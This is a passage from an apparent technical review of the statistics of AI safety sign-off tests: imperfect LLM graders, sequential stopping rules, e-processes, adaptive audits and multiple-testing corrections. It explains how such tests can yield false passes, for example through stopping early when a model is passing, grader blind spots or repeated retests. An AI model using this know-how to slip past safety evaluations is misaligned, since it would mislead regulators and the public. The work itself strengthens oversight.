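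Another way to narrow the gap is to restrict the grader's rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate, TPR and FPR together, keeping TPR and FPR within 75% intervals calculated from the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% in a version that also sorted outputs by the grader's confidence. But the method deliberately allows some bias, and a 75% interval misses the true rate about a quarter of the time. A low average error doesn't guarantee a low false-pass rate, so a sign-off test based on this method would need its false-pass rate checked separately.

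### The stated guarantee

Feng and colleagues prove that their test's false-pass rate is at most 5% plus a term that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of each sample size, with an unspecified constant. This is weaker than the "finite-sample Type-I error control" they say the test guarantees, which here means a false-pass rate of at most 5% at any sample size. For 50 failures, one over the square root is 0.14, so the theorem does not rule out a false-pass rate of 15%. The bound includes the extra term because the cut-off relies on a normal approximation, which they list as a limitation for very small calibration sets and rare failures.

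The 5% is also an average over calibration sets, although the theorem is worded as if the figure held for each set. In the worked case, the grader wrongly flags seven or eight of the 150 harmless outputs on average. If it happens to flag 14, the cut-off rises to 13.8% and a model at the limit passes about 78% of the time.

In the worked case, the false-pass rate averaged over all possible calibration results is just under 3%, below the intended 5%, because overestimating the FPR also increases the estimated variance, which widens the margin. Overestimating the TPR has the opposite effect: it lowers the estimated variance and narrows the margin. Suppose a grader never flags harmless outputs but misses one failure in ten, and the calibration set has 20 failures. The grader catches all 20 with a probability of 12%. The estimated TPR is then 100% with an estimated variance of zero, so the cut-off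 is 9.5%, but a model at the 10% limit has a flagged rate of only 9%. Averaged over all calibration sets, such a model passes about 13% of the time, well above the intended 5%.

PPI++ has a similar weakness. If people find no failures in the human-labelled sample, Feng and colleagues' formulas give a weight, an estimate and a standard error of zero, so the model passes. With 200 human labels and a limit of 1%, this happens to 13% of models whose true failure rate is 1%. Resampling the calibration results doesn't solve the problem either. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses resampling to include uncertainty about its grader in its intervals, with 61 correct labels out of 70 for one rate and 91 out of 94 for the other. If all 70 had been correct, every resample would also have given 100%, and the intervals would have included no uncertainty about that rate.

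Exact bounds avoid the problem. After 20 catches out of 20, the lower 97.5% bound on the TPR is 83%. If the evaluator uses this bound and assumes that the FPR is zero, the converted limit is 8.3%. A cut-off of 7.8% then keeps the remaining risk at 2.5%, so the total false-pass rate is at most about 5%. This approach lowers power.

### Graders and rare failures

An imperfect grader is especially troublesome when the limit is low. With a limit of 0.1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the converted limit is 1.089%, and a model that never fails still has 1% of its outputs flagged. To pass that model 80% of the time, the test would need about 77,000 human-labelled harmless outputs, even if the number of graded outputs were unlimited. If people labelled every output, a zero-failure test would need only the 2,995 outputs calculated earlier.

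It takes less work to have people check every flagged output, so that false alarms no longer count. If a model's failure rate is exactly at the limit, the probability that an output is both a failure and flagged is 0.09%, so a model with no confirmed failures needs 3,328 graded outputs to pass. If the model never fails, people would have to check only about 33 of them.

This design relies on the grader to catch most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a system in commercial use whose grader caught only about 20% of defects. In one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can't correct this, because a flagged rate of zero gives an estimated failure rate of zero or below. A bound is still possible. With a TPR of 20% and no false alarms, a clean result supports a limit of 10% only after 149 outputs, compared with 29 for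 a perfect grader. (*Catching One in Five* measured the 20% by type of defect and not by conversational turn, so it treats its own corrections as rough illustrations.)

### Graders calibrated on other outputs

Estimating the TPR requires examples of failures, which a safe model seldom produces. The calibration set in the worked case has 50 failures among 200 outputs, but a random sample of 200 from a model at the 10% limit would contain only about 20. The evaluator must have found the extra failures by some means other than random sampling.

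Choosing which outputs people label by the grader's flags can bias the estimated TPR and FPR. Suppose people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs from a model at the limit. About 67 of the flagged outputs are failures, but only about one of the unflagged ones is. The TPR calculated directly from these 200 labels is 98% and the FPR is 25%, which would raise the converted limit from 13.5% to about 33%. Weighting each label by the actual share of flagged or unflagged outputs removes the bias. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan et al., 2026) proposes a method for the related problem of human ratings that come from a biased sample.

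The other source is an older model, which breaks Feng and colleagues' assumption that both datasets are random samples from the model under test. Their experiments drew both from the same data. Suppose the grader catches 90% of the older model's failures but only 70% of the new model's, perhaps because its failures are subtler. If the new model's true failure rate is at the 10% limit, its flagged rate is 11.5% instead of 13.5%, and it passes about 32% of the time with the corrected cut-off. More labels from the older model make this worse by moving the cut-off toward 12.9%, where the new model passes almost every time.

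Differences of this size occur in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two language models grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On biology, one grader had a J of 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With one calibration shared between Gemma and Qwen, the Rogan–Gladen estimate showed Gemma 21.8 points behind (95% interval 11.7 to 34.1). PPI++, which used human labels on each model's own answers, correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 13.7 points.

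An evaluator can check for such a difference by estimating J separately for each model, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. On mathematics, the other grader's J was 0.12 lower for Gemma, with an interval from 0.25 lower to 0.02 higher, so the data were consistent with no difference. Yet under the shared calibration, Gemma appeared to be 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, although the models were almost tied. Fiedler therefore treats the comparison of J as a warning signal that can't by itself justify sharing a calibration.

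The check also requires human labels on the new model's outputs, which removes much of the saving from reusing old labels. The new labels are worth paying for in a sign-off test, because if the developer used the same grader during training to find and remove failures, the remaining failures may well be the ones the grader tends to miss. A TPR measured on an older model would then be too high for the new one.

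## Testing in stages and stopping early

Human labels and long agent runs are expensive, so evaluators can save money by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the verdict seems clear. But each check gives a dangerous model another chance to pass, so the cut-off for stopping early has to account for repeated checks.

### Repeated looks with an ordinary cut-off

Suppose the evaluator plans to test the chat model on 200 requests but also checks the results after the first 100. Both times, the evaluator uses the cut-off for a single look, 1.645 standard errors below the 20% limit, which is 13.4% after 100 requests and 15.3% after 200. A model at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing at each look. These chances overlap because the second look includes the first 100 requests, so the model passes at least once about 8% of the time.

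In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how fast this error grows for several kinds of data, with exact results for yes/no outcomes. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* lists the growth for a two-sided 5% test on normally distributed data.

| Equally spaced looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
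| Chance of at least one false positive | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

With no limit on the number of looks at the data, the chance of crossing the cut-off reaches 100%. The measured rate keeps fluctuating around the true rate, and eventually a fluctuation is large enough relative to the shrinking standard error to cross it.

*Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports similar error rates for yes/no outcomes in simulated comparisons of two websites, above 8% for two looks and 11% for four. When the simulated experimenter stopped early only to give up on finding a difference, the error rate fell below 5%, but power also fell below its 80% target. The equivalent in a sign-off test is to stop early only to fail a model, which cannot create false passes but fails more safe models. A developer who wants a release has the opposite incentive, to stop when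 the model is passing and continue when it is failing.

### Planned looks with stricter cut-offs

Group-sequential designs fix the number and timing of the looks in advance and use a stricter cut-off to compensate for the repeated testing. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two best-known versions. Pocock's rule places the cut-off the same number of standard errors from the limit at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming cut-off is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate, because its distance from the limit in standard errors is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

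When the chat model's results are looked at after 100 and 200 requests, Pocock's distance is 1.875 standard errors at both looks. The O'Brien–Fleming distance is 2.37 standard errors at the first look and 1.68 at the second.

| Rule | Most harmful answers in 100 | Most harmful answers in 200 | Approximate false-pass rate at the limit | Chance that a model at 10% passes at the first look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
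| Ordinary cut-off twice | 13 | 30 | 8% | 88% |
| Pocock | 12 | 29 | 5% | 80% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 10 | 30 | 5% | 58% |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule allows as many harmful answers in 200 as a test with a single look, so the early look has almost no downside. Pocock's rule stops early more often but is slightly stricter at the end.

More looks at the data require a stricter significance level at each look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that each of ten looks must use a level of 1.07% to keep the overall error rate at 5%. He also insisted that the protocol specify the number and timing of the looks. O'Brien–Fleming designs need only modestly more data. The protocol in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* has three looks, at levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and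 4.37%, and needs 560 patients for 90% power instead of 546.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

An evaluator can also check the results after every trial. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares how probable the results so far would be at the target value and at the limit. The test stops when the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities reaches an upper or lower boundary.

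Take a limit of 5%, a target of 1%, a false-pass rate of 5% and a power of 80%. Each trial changes the score as follows:

$$\text{clean trial: } \ln\frac{0.99}{0.95} = +0.041 \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.01}{0.05} = -1.61$$

The model passes when the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, and fails when the score drops to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. The upper boundary corresponds to a ratio of 16, so every sequence of results that leads to a pass is at least 16 times as probable for a model at the target as for one at the limit. If 80% of models at the target pass, at most 80%/16, or 5%, of models at the limit can pass.

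A model with no failures passes after 68 trials, because 2.77/0.0412 is 67.2. Each failure cancels about 39 clean trials. The test stops and the model fails if it has a failure in the first two trials or a second failure by trial 42. A model whose only failure comes after the second trial passes after 108 trials.

Wald estimated the average length of the test by dividing the expected final score by the average change per trial. At the target, the expected final score is 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56, or 1.91. The average change is 0.99 × 0.0412 − 0.01 × 1.61, or 0.0247, so the test takes about 77 trials on average. At the limit, it takes about 32. The fixed plan described earlier, which allows two failures in 124 trials, is longer, but its power is 87% rather than the 80% required here.

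Wald's approximation is poor here because it assumes that the score stops exactly on a boundary, whereas one failure moves the score by more than the distance from the starting point to the lower boundary. Adding the probabilities of all possible sequences is more accurate.

| True rate | SPRT: pass probability | SPRT: average trials | Fixed 124-trial plan: pass probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 71 | over 99.9% |
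| 1% (the target) | 89% | 91 | 87% |
| 2% | 59% | 97 | 55% |
| 5% (the limit) | 5.4% | 47 | 5.0% |

For a model at the target, the real saving is therefore 27%, not the 38% from Wald's approximation. The SPRT's actual power is as high as the fixed plan's, but its false-pass rate is slightly above 5%. An evaluator who must keep that rate at or below 5% can require a ratio of 20 (1/0.05) instead of 16, which raises the number of clean trials from 68 to 73.

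Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential test for dangerous capabilities needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. That is plausible, but the saving depends on which fixed plan is used for comparison. With the numbers above, a model that never fails passes after 68 trials, which is 45% fewer than the 124-trial plan requires but nine more than the 59 required by the zero-failure test.

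*AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on checking whether an update has damaged an AI agent, applies the SPRT to a required success rate of 90%. The null hypothesis is that the agent still meets this rate, and the test allows a 5% chance of failing an agent at 90% and a 10% chance of passing one at 80%. The paper reports a fixed sample size of 109 trials and an SPRT average of 52 trials for the agent at 90% and 34 for the agent at 80%. The figure of 34 looks too low, because Wald's formula with these error rates gives an average of about 54 trials in both cases, which is still about half the fixed sample size.

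### Models between the target and the limit

At a true rate of about 2.5%, the gains from clean trials and the losses from failures balance, so the score has no tendency to move toward either boundary. If the trials are independent, chance still eventually carries the score across a boundary, and the average length of the test is finite. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* overstates the problem when it says that a clinical trial would continue indefinitely if the treatment's effect lay between the two hypotheses, which it suggests may be why the SPRT never caught on in medicine.

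The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) can need fewer requests on average than a fixed-size test. For a limit of 20% and a target of 18%, the fixed-size test needs 2,408 requests. Wald's approximation, which is more accurate when each result changes the score only slightly, gives an SPRT average of about 1,490 requests for a model at the target and about 1,660 for one at 19%.

The SPRT's main drawback is that it has no maximum length. In the test with a limit of 5%, 16% of models at the target and 24% of models at 2% need more than 124 trials. An evaluator with a fixed budget can set a maximum and fail any model that has not passed by then. This can only reduce false passes, but it also reduces power. With a maximum of 124 trials, the SPRT passes 73% of models at the target, while a fixed plan of 124 trials passes 87%. Sequential testing is therefore better suited to evaluators who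 run many tests and care about the average number of trials than to those with a single fixed budget.

### E-processes and betting

An e-process generalises the SPRT by treating evidence as winnings in a game. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each trial, that the model will fail less often than the limit allows. Let $m$ be the limit and $X_t$ the result of trial $t$, which can be any score between 0 and 1. The wealth after $n$ trials is

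$$W_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big[1+\lambda_t(m-X_t)\big], \qquad 0\le\lambda_t\le\frac{1}{1-m}$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. The upper limit on $\lambda_t$ keeps the wealth from becoming negative. The evaluator may base each bet on earlier results but not on the result that it concerns.

If the model's true rate is at or above the limit, $m-X_t$ averages zero or less, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of the wealth ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20. Otherwise, an evaluator who quit on reaching 20 would have an expected final wealth above the starting wealth of 1, which is impossible in a fair or unfavourable game. The evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every trial and stop for any reason, and the false-pass rate will be at most 5% if the model passes only when the wealth has reached 20.

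With a limit of 5%, a bet of 0.842 multiplies the wealth by 1.042 after a clean trial and by 0.2 after a failure. The SPRT uses the same factors, and with them the wealth reaches 20 after 73 clean trials. The largest permitted bet, 1.053, multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95 after a clean trial and reduces it to zero after a failure. With this bet, the wealth reaches 20 after 59 clean trials, so the test is the same as the zero-failure test.

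The proof uses only the average of $X_t$ and the fact that $X_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the variance. Estimating the variance helps in choosing the bets, and a bad estimate slows the growth of the wealth but does not raise the false-pass rate.

This protection requires more data than Stein's two-stage test needed in the earlier agent evaluation. The limit there was a 40% completion rate, and 18 batches of cyberattack tasks averaged 34.6%. With the largest permitted bet, each batch multiplies the wealth by the share of tasks not completed, divided by 0.6. A batch with a completion rate of 36% multiplies it by 1.07, and one with 50% multiplies it by 0.83. After all 18 batches, the wealth is only 4.3, which is too low for the agent to pass. If later batches gave similar results, it would pass after about 37 batches in total. Stein's test needed half as many,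 but it assumes normal scores. Hoeffding's inequality, which like the betting test assumes only bounded scores, would need about 506 batches to pass an agent with the same average.

Correlated items can still break the guarantee. In a family of similar prompts, one clean result makes the next more likely to be clean, so the evaluator can profit from betting even when the model is at the limit. If prompts come in families of ten whose results are always identical, 73 prompts in a row cover only eight families, and a model at the 5% limit has a 66% chance of failing in none of them. Placing one bet on each family's average score fixes this.

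The limit must also be known. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on when AI agents can safely reuse stored sequences of steps, writes the SPRT as a bet and proves that its stated error rate no longer holds if the evaluator estimates the limit from data. This affects tests with an imperfect grader, because the limit on flagged outputs then depends on the grader's estimated error rates. If the true limit is 4% but the evaluator estimates 5%, the SPRT above passes a model at the true limit 13% of the time.

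### Audits that search for weak spots

Evaluators often choose the next test case because of what went wrong in the last one. An ordinary test cannot handle this, because the cases are no longer a random sample. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-processes to work out what such a search can prove. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. (In their paper, a higher score is better.)

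The audit tests two opposing hypotheses at once. One is that the system has no failure mode, and the other is that the auditor's search will find one within a set budget of cases and keep drawing from it afterwards. Rejecting the first hypothesis shows that the system has a failure mode, and rejecting the second means that the system has passed this particular audit. Each hypothesis has its own wealth, which measures the evidence against it, and the audit stops when either wealth reaches 20. Only one of the hypotheses can be true, so the overall error rate stays at 5% without a correction for testing both.

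An auditor can find a weak spot quickly. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Random sampling from all categories would give an average of 88%, above their threshold of 83%, and would miss the weak categories. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on those categories without being told which category a case belonged to. If an auditor samples only from the category with 58% agreement and bets on that rate, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 0.58/0.83 and a wrong one by 0.42/0.17. By Wald's approximation, the wealth then reaches 20 after about 17 cases. This is consistent with another of their experiments, in which an auditor who knew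 the weak spot in advance needed 15 to 25 cases.

Passing takes much longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before the budget runs out, no valid test can reject the auditor's hypothesis more often when it is false than when it is true. Only results after that point can count toward a pass. If the auditor's chosen cases average 88% after the budget runs out, against the threshold of 83%, and the auditor bets on exactly 88%, the wealth takes about 310 more cases to reach 20.

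The larger problem for a sign-off test is that a system can pass because the auditor missed its weak spot. In an experiment with artificial weak spots in science questions, Zhou and colleagues also tried auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance. These auditors often missed the weak spot, so the system frequently passed. These passes are not errors under the test's definition, since the system did pass that audit. But a regulator would be badly misled if they read the 5% as the risk of clearing a system with a weak spot. A pass shows that the system has no failure mode only if the auditor is certain to find any that exists, and even then the proof requires the budget to grow without limit. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming that a system has no failure mode when the auditor is weak, and they leave measuring an auditor's strength to future work.

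### Choosing which items to label

*CELEUS* (2026) applies e-processes to an ordinary benchmark score when labels are expensive. A small language model first predicts the tested model's score on each item. The method then randomly selects items to label, favouring those whose predictions seem most likely to be wrong. It weights each correction to a prediction by the inverse of the item's chance of selection, so that favouring some items doesn't bias the score. A separate wealth measures the evidence against each possible value of the average score. The confidence interval contains the values whose wealth is still below its threshold, and it stays valid however often the evaluator checks it.

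The experiments stopped when the 95% interval was 5 percentage points wide. On three language benchmarks with 68,000 to 128,000 items, reaching that width took 54% to 62% fewer labels than an e-process with simple random sampling. On the knowledge benchmark MMLU, for example, it took 3,242 labels instead of 8,144. A version that chose items at random and made no predictions needed 37% to 46% fewer labels, so most of the reduction came from a better way of building the interval. The method reduces only the number of labels, because the tested model has to answer every item before the selection starts.

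*CELEUS* also tested Cer-Eval, the adaptive method described earlier. Cer-Eval uses the same results to divide the benchmark into groups and to calculate the interval, and its proof does not cover this reuse. In a simulation designed to expose the problem, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*. This shows that Cer-Eval's guarantee can fail, but the simulation does not measure how often it fails on real benchmarks.

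Stopping at a certain width does not produce a pass or fail verdict. Since the interval is valid at any time, an evaluator could pass a model as soon as the upper end falls below the limit, but this would work badly for small safety benchmarks. *CELEUS* adds a margin that depends only on the size of the benchmark to extend the result to the wider population of items. With 400 items, the margin is 7.4 percentage points, so even a model with no failures could not pass a limit of 5%. The benchmark would need at least 877 items, whereas the zero-failure test needs 59. The design suits large collections of items that are costly to label. It requires that the items be independent draws from the population and that every remaining item keep a minimum chance of selection.

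### Stopping when the estimate is precise

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a tool that also stops testing once its estimate is precise enough. The tool, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), uses a Bayesian model that combines the results of all items while allowing each item its own success rate. It repeatedly calculates a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the true rate with 97% probability according to the model. By default, testing stops when this interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. It can also stop when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. The tool applies these rules both to the repeated runs of one item and to the whole group of items.

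Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, with three kinds of scoring and three levels of performance. Each setting had about 200 items, each run ten times. The evaluation ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the early and full scores on the same data. Optstop would have removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials overall, and between 59% and 84% for pass/fail scoring. The early and full scores differed by 0.6 percentage points on average and by at most 2.2.

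The savings depend heavily on running each item ten times. If the variance splits evenly between items and runs, as assumed for the chat model, 2,000 trials on 200 items carry only as much information as 364 items run once each, so much of the planned testing added little. Pilditch acknowledges that leaner designs will save less. The comparison also shows only that the early score is close to the full score, and both could be some distance from the true rate.

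Because optstop averages the success rates of the items in the test, its interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items. This matters for a sign-off test. With 200 requests and the chat model's variances, the choice of requests alone would make a 97% interval 8.7 points wide, so a 5-point interval is much too narrow for a limit on all users' requests.

### The safeguard near zero

A precision rule is most dangerous when the tested model rarely succeeds at a harmful task. A long run of failures narrows the interval, so the test stops before a success has had much chance to appear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that finding a single rare success can be the purpose of such a test. Optstop therefore becomes stricter when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to be narrower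 than 1 point instead of 5. For the other stopping rule, it divides the permitted rate of shrinkage by five.

A simpler model than optstop's illustrates the effect. It assumes that all items have the same success rate and that every rate is equally likely before testing. If the agent never succeeds, the 97% interval becomes narrower than 5 percentage points after 68 attempts, but the safeguard continues the test to 348. An agent with a true success rate of 1% has a 50% chance of no successes in 68 attempts, but only a 3% chance in 348. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of no successes in 348 attempts is still 71%.

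Two details limit the safeguard's use for very rare harms. Pilditch tested it separately, but none of the nine main settings triggered it, because their lowest success rate was about 5%. The model for pass/fail scores also keeps every item's success rate above about 0.25% for numerical stability, so the interval can never lie entirely below a limit of 0.1%.

### Whether the stopping rule should count

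Pilditch justifies repeatedly checking a Bayesian interval with the stopping rule principle, which holds that the reason for stopping does not affect what the data show. A Bayesian conclusion depends on the prior and on the probability of the observed results at each possible true rate, and neither would change if the evaluator had planned to stop at a different point. The statistician Peter Armitage took the opposite view of medical trials, making error rates the main requirement. Anscombe (1963) disputed this view in *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of Armitage's work.

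Both sides can be right about the same data. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 5% and two evaluators each observe one failure in 93 trials. One had planned 93 trials, while the other had planned a 59-trial test that allowed no failures and extended it after seeing one. If every true failure rate was equally likely beforehand, both should conclude that there is about a 95% probability that the model's rate is below 5%. Yet, as calculated earlier, the first procedure passes 5.0% of models whose true failure rate is exactly 5%, and the second passes 7.5%.

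Bayesians reply that a regulator has to decide about this model, so what the evaluator would have done after other results is irrelevant. If true rates follow the prior, at least 95% of the models that pass at a 95% probability of being below the limit are in fact below it, however often the evaluator checks the results. But a regulator seldom knows how the true rates of submitted models are distributed, and a developer that tunes its models until they pass will submit many near the limit. The developer may also control when testing stops. Someone who checks after every trial, with no maximum number of trials, will eventually reach a 95% probability for any model exactly at the limit. A regulator who has promised to clear at most 5% of such models therefore has to account for the stopping rule.

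E-processes remove much of the conflict. The SPRT's likelihood ratio depends only on the results, as a Bayesian would want, and requiring it to reach 20 for a pass limits false passes to 5% under every stopping rule. This takes 73 clean trials instead of 59, unless the evaluator makes the largest bet, in which case a model that fails once can never pass.

Optstop has no such bound. Pilditch says it guarantees the width of the interval but not how often the interval contains the true rate. In a simulation with moderate differences between items, the nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. If the misses fell equally on both sides, a rule that passed models whose whole interval lay below the limit would pass about 10% of models at the limit, instead of the nominal 3%. A regulator using optstop for a sign-off test could simulate the whole procedure, including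 the stopping rule, for models at the limit and lower the cut-off until no more than 5% of them passed.

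## Release decisions that combine several tests

Each design so far turns the results of one test into one verdict. A release decision often depends on several verdicts, for example one on help with weapons, one on cyberattacks and one on harmful answers in ordinary chat. The combined error rates differ greatly depending on whether a model must pass every test, each pass supports a separate claim, or one pass out of several attempts is enough.

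### Requirements that a model must all meet

Suppose a model must pass ten tests to be released, one for each requirement, and each test has a 5% false-pass rate. A model that violates one requirement is released only if it passes the test for that requirement, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other nine tests can only lower this figure, so the evaluator doesn't need to make any test stricter. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union test. As *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains, there is only one opportunity to make the error, which here means releasing a model that violates a requirement.

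False fails do accumulate, because a safe model has ten opportunities to fail. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a model at the target on every requirement passes all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, proved both results for product experiments at Spotify. They correct for the accumulation by dividing the permitted false-fail rate by the number of tests. To clear 80% of models at the target with ten tests, each test needs 98% power. The table applies this correction to tests with a limit of 20% and a target of 10%.

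| Number of tests | Safe models cleared if each test has 80% power | Power each test needs to clear 80% | Requests per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 83 |
| 2 | 64% | 90% | 109 |
| 5 | 33% | 96% | 140 |
| 10 | 11% | 98% | 163 |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 184 |

Ten tests therefore need about twice as many requests each as a single test. The second column assumes that the verdicts are independent. If the same models tend to pass every test, more models pass all of them, up to 80% if the verdicts always agree. The values in the last two columns are sufficient however the verdicts are correlated. A developer can also avoid most false fails by building a safer model. A model with a true rate of 5% on every requirement would pass all ten 83-request tests about 97% of the time.

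Loosening the individual tests would recover the lost power. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), calls this unacceptable for drugs that must work on several aspects of a disease. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, object that the rule can be far stricter than intended. If a drug has no effect on either of two aspects and the tests are independent, it passes both at the 2.5% level only 0.06% of the time. Testing each at 15.8% would bring the combined rate back to 2.5%. But their calculation assumes that the drug fails on both aspects. An AI model that easily meets one requirement and sits at the limit of the other would pass 15.8% of the time under the looser rule, so the regulator's position is right for a sign-off test.

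Another way to keep the power is to merge the requirements into one score. The FDA allows such composite measures but warns that an important component can get worse while the total improves. In a safety test, a merged score can similarly hide a high failure rate in one category. If the chat model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in nine categories and 60% in the tenth, the average is 15%, which is below the limit of 20%.

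Developers may also add alarms, which block a release only if they detect a problem. Spotify's rule includes alarms for metrics that have significantly worsened and for faults in the experiment. Alarms can't raise the false-pass rate, but they add false fails. If the alarms together block 5% of sound releases by mistake, each of the ten tests needs 98.4% power instead of 98%, according to Schultzberg and colleagues' formula. If they block 20% or more, no sample size can raise the overall power to 80%.

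### Separate claims about many capabilities

A developer might test a model for ten dangerous capabilities and publish a claim that the model lacks each capability whose test it passes. If the model is exactly at the limit for all ten, and the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one wrong claim is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 capabilities it is about 64%.

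The error rate depends on what the developer claims. If the developer publishes the single claim "The model lacks all ten capabilities" only when all ten tests pass, the false-pass rate is at most 5%, for the reason given above. If the claim is instead "The model lacks these seven", with the results determining which seven, the developer has several chances to be wrong, and the probability of at least one false pass can exceed 5%.

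The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of claims. With ten capabilities and a permitted error rate of 5%, each test has a false-pass rate of 0.5%, and the chance of at least one wrong claim is at most 5%, however the tests are correlated. For a zero-failure test with a failure-rate limit of 5%, the correction raises the number of clean trials required per capability from 59 to 104. This number grows slowly, reaching 149 with 100 capabilities. However, a model with a true failure rate of 1% passes the 104-trial test only 35% of the time, compared with 55% for the 59-trial test.

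*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated tests of 20 outcomes. When no effect was real, uncorrected tests produced at least one false positive 64% of the time, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.7%. When three effects were real, tests with the correction detected only 1.27 of them on average.

Less strict corrections check the p-values in order of size, where a p-value is the probability that a model at the limit would do at least as well as the tested one. The Holm procedure compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with 5%/$m$, the next with 5%/($m$ − 1), and so on, accepting each claim until a p-value is too large. The Hochberg procedure uses the same levels but starts with the largest p-value. Once a p-value is small enough, it accepts that claim and every claim with a smaller p-value. Holm is valid however the tests are correlated.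 According to the FDA guidance, Hochberg is valid for independent tests and usually for positively correlated ones, but can fail when tests are negatively correlated.

The Simes correction, which Simes (1986), in *An improved Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance*, proposed, also uses the ordered p-values $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$. It rejects the hypothesis that every capability is at or above its limit if

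$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{m}\times 5\% \quad\text{for at least one } j$$

For independent tests, the error rate is exactly 5% when every capability is at its limit. But rejecting this hypothesis shows only that at least one capability is below its limit, not which. Hommel's *A stagewise rejective multiple test procedure based on a modified Bonferroni test* (1988) therefore gives a further procedure for claims about individual capabilities. The table compares the corrections on two invented sets of p-values for three capabilities.

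| Method | 0.010, 0.030, 0.040 | 0.030, 0.032, 0.200 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | All three absent | First two absent |
| Bonferroni | First absent | No claim |
| Holm | First absent | No claim |
| Hochberg | All three absent | No claim |
| Simes | At least one absent | At least one absent |

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections for tests of several dangerous capabilities. A regulator who receives a Simes result should check what it shows, because evidence that at least one capability is absent is a poor reason to release a model.

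Whether separate claims need a correction depends on the decisions that follow. Niehaus and colleagues point out that the FDA is almost certain to make at least one error across all its decisions, but that correcting for all of them together would stop almost every new treatment. If a developer will remove one safeguard for each capability it reports as absent, a regulator may care more about the expected number of wrong removals than about the chance of at least one. With ten capabilities at the limit, the expected number of wrong removals is 0.5 without a correction and 0.05 with Bonferroni.

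### Corrections when the test presumes safety

All of these corrections make it harder to reject the null hypothesis. Like an overestimated standard error, they therefore protect the public only if the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous. Suppose a "no detected harm" rule checks ten kinds of harm, and each check has an 80% chance of detecting a given increase in harm at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction lowers that chance to about 46%, so a check would miss such an increase 54% of the time instead of 20%. Zhang and colleagues' simulation with 32 groups, described earlier, shows the same effect.

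*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for studies of how much AI helps people cause harm, recommends lenient corrections for multiple testing and reporting both raw and corrected p-values. It also recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and equivalence tests when a result isn't significant. Lenient corrections help, but an equivalence or non-inferiority test is better because an underpowered study can't pass it just by finding no significant effect.

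### Retests and many checkpoints

The error rate also grows when a developer needs only one pass. A model at the limit that takes ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-pass rate, passes at least one of them 40% of the time. The same applies to ten different checkpoints, saved versions of a model from training, if all ten are at the limit. (If a checkpoint passes because retraining has made it safe, the pass is correct.)

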